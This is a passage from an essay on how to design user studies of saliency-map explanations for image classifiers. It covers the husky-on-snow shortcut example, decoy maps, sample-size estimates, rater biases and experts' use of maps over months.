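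Every group should see the same photos, including the group without maps. A heatmap laid over a photo also shows the photo, which *SketchXplain* (2026) treats as an unfair leak of the input. Sixt and colleagues gave their comparison group 50 pictures sorted by the network's score, and neither of the two more elaborate explanations they tested did better overall. They didn't test saliency maps, but a map should have to beat an equally well-organised set of examples.

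Participants should see maps of both models for images with and without the shortcut, because either model's map can look fine when the shortcut is absent and suspicious when it is present.

This can conflict with the need for equal accuracy. The shortcut husky model fails on a husky on grass, so anyone who sees that output can find the fault without a map. To avoid this, researchers can show participants only huskies on snow and other dogs on grass while they study the models. Huskies on grass and empty snowfields can be saved for the test, when participants predict the output without seeing it.

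Withholding the answer also stops people from approving a map just because the answer is right. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants judged maps of photos that contained at least two objects, and learned which object each map was for only after responding. This tests whether people can tell from a map which object it is for. But a map could pass by outlining the object even if the model had relied on something else, so participants in the crossed design should answer questions about the model's behaviour on new images.

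### Measuring more than approval

Acceptance is an imperfect measure of what people have learned about a model. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that participants would call a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. In the invented example, some of the 45% who accepted the unsound model might have done so despite noticing that it relied on snow. Sixt and colleagues instead asked participants which attributes affected the network's output. A crossed study could ask the same question, have people predict outputs for new images, and only then ask whether they would use the model.

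Shafti and colleagues had each participant predict a grade, see the network's prediction and then revise their answer if they wished. They measured reliance by the size of the revision rather than by asking participants how much they trusted the advice.

Ratings can still show whether people find a map confusing or unpleasant to use, but they are less reliable as a measure of understanding. Baer and colleagues, who controlled how correct their heatmaps were, found that people's ratings were related to their performance only when the heatmaps were completely correct. With a real saliency method, nobody knows whether the heatmaps are completely correct.

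### How many people to recruit

Each participant should see one model with one display. Mohseni, Block and Ragan point out in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (2021) that people can't unlearn what they saw in one round before the next. For this reason, Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment in which participants always saw the images first without explanations and then with them.

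Six separate groups require many people, especially since the result depends on a difference between two gaps. If each person makes one yes-or-no decision, the number needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85}{d^2}\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i(1-p_i),$$

where $d$ is the difference between the gaps and the $p_i$ are the acceptance rates in the four groups being compared. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

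In the invented example, the acceptance rates for the faithful map and no map are 0.80, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.70, which gives $d = 0.35$. The study would then need about 53 people per group, or 318 in all. If the faithful map lowered acceptance of the unsound model only to 0.65, $d$ would be 0.15, and the study would need about 282 people per group, or nearly 1,700 in all. Asking each person for several decisions would reduce the number of people needed, but one person's answers tend to be alike, so each extra decision would add less information than a decision from a new person.

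Few studies have been that large. Shafti and colleagues had 167 participants for 12 combinations of conditions, about 14 for each. Colin and colleagues had about 30 per group and paid each person $1.40. At that rate, 1,700 online participants would cost around $2,400, but recruiting 1,700 radiologists would be close to impossible. Researchers who need specialists will probably have to use fewer groups or look only for large effects.

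### The look of the map and the habits of raters

A decoy has to resemble the faithful map in style, or people may respond to its appearance. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how much appearance matters by displaying Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or masks that mark each pixel as important or not. Each of the 90 participants completed 60 trials with one kind of display. In each trial, they selected which of nine versions of a map, each with different display settings, captured the object well.

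The kind of display made little difference for maps that fitted the object poorly. As the fit improved, approval rose faster for heatmaps and contours than for masks. In one case, a participant who saw heatmaps of a polar bear approved six of the nine versions, while another who saw masks made from the same saliency map approved three. People seem able to discount the faint regions of a heatmap, whereas a mask gives every marked pixel the same weight.

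People were also more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. They approved an average of 3.59 versions when the map spread beyond the object and 2.41 when it missed part of the object. People could therefore approve a decoy only because it covers a larger area than the faithful map.

Mohseni and colleagues found a similar habit when 200 online participants rated Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. Stray highlights on the background lowered the ratings less than failing to highlight parts of the animal did. Other participants rated LIME maps for the same photos and classifier. The relationship between ratings and the maps' agreement with human annotations differed between the two methods, which Mohseni and colleagues attribute to LIME's blocky look.

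No participant rated any Grad-CAM map below 3, even though several maps agreed poorly with the human annotations. Mohseni and colleagues see this as a sign of bias, but the ratings may have been reasonable. The poorly matching maps came from photos with several animals and marked only one of them. One cat is enough to justify the label "cat", so such a map could be faithful. The study assumed the maps were faithful and compared them only with human annotations, so its results can't show whether the ratings or the annotations were the better guide to the maps' quality.

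These habits would lead participants to mark down the shortcut husky model's true map heavily, because it misses almost the whole dog. They could also explain part of the preference for adversarially trained networks, since some students complained that the ordinary network's maps were too noisy. To limit these effects, researchers can give the faithful map and the decoy the same colours, resolution and size of highlighted area.

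### Experts at work over months

Even a well-designed crossed study lasts an hour or so, and its results may not apply to experts who use a model every day. Sokol and Vogt note that tests with real experts, models and tasks can give very different results from simplified ones. According to work cited by Mohseni and colleagues, the time people spend with a tool is one of the most important influences on their trust in it. A radiologist might learn over several months which odd-looking maps are harmless, or stop looking at the maps.

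The proportion of unsound models also differs between a study and practice. In a crossed study, half of the participants see an unsound model, and all of them can infer from the questions that something could be wrong. In a hospital, a doctor might see hundreds of reassuring maps before one that reveals a shortcut. To find out whether the doctor would still notice it, researchers need to follow the same people through their ordinary work and record what they do when a suspicious map appears.
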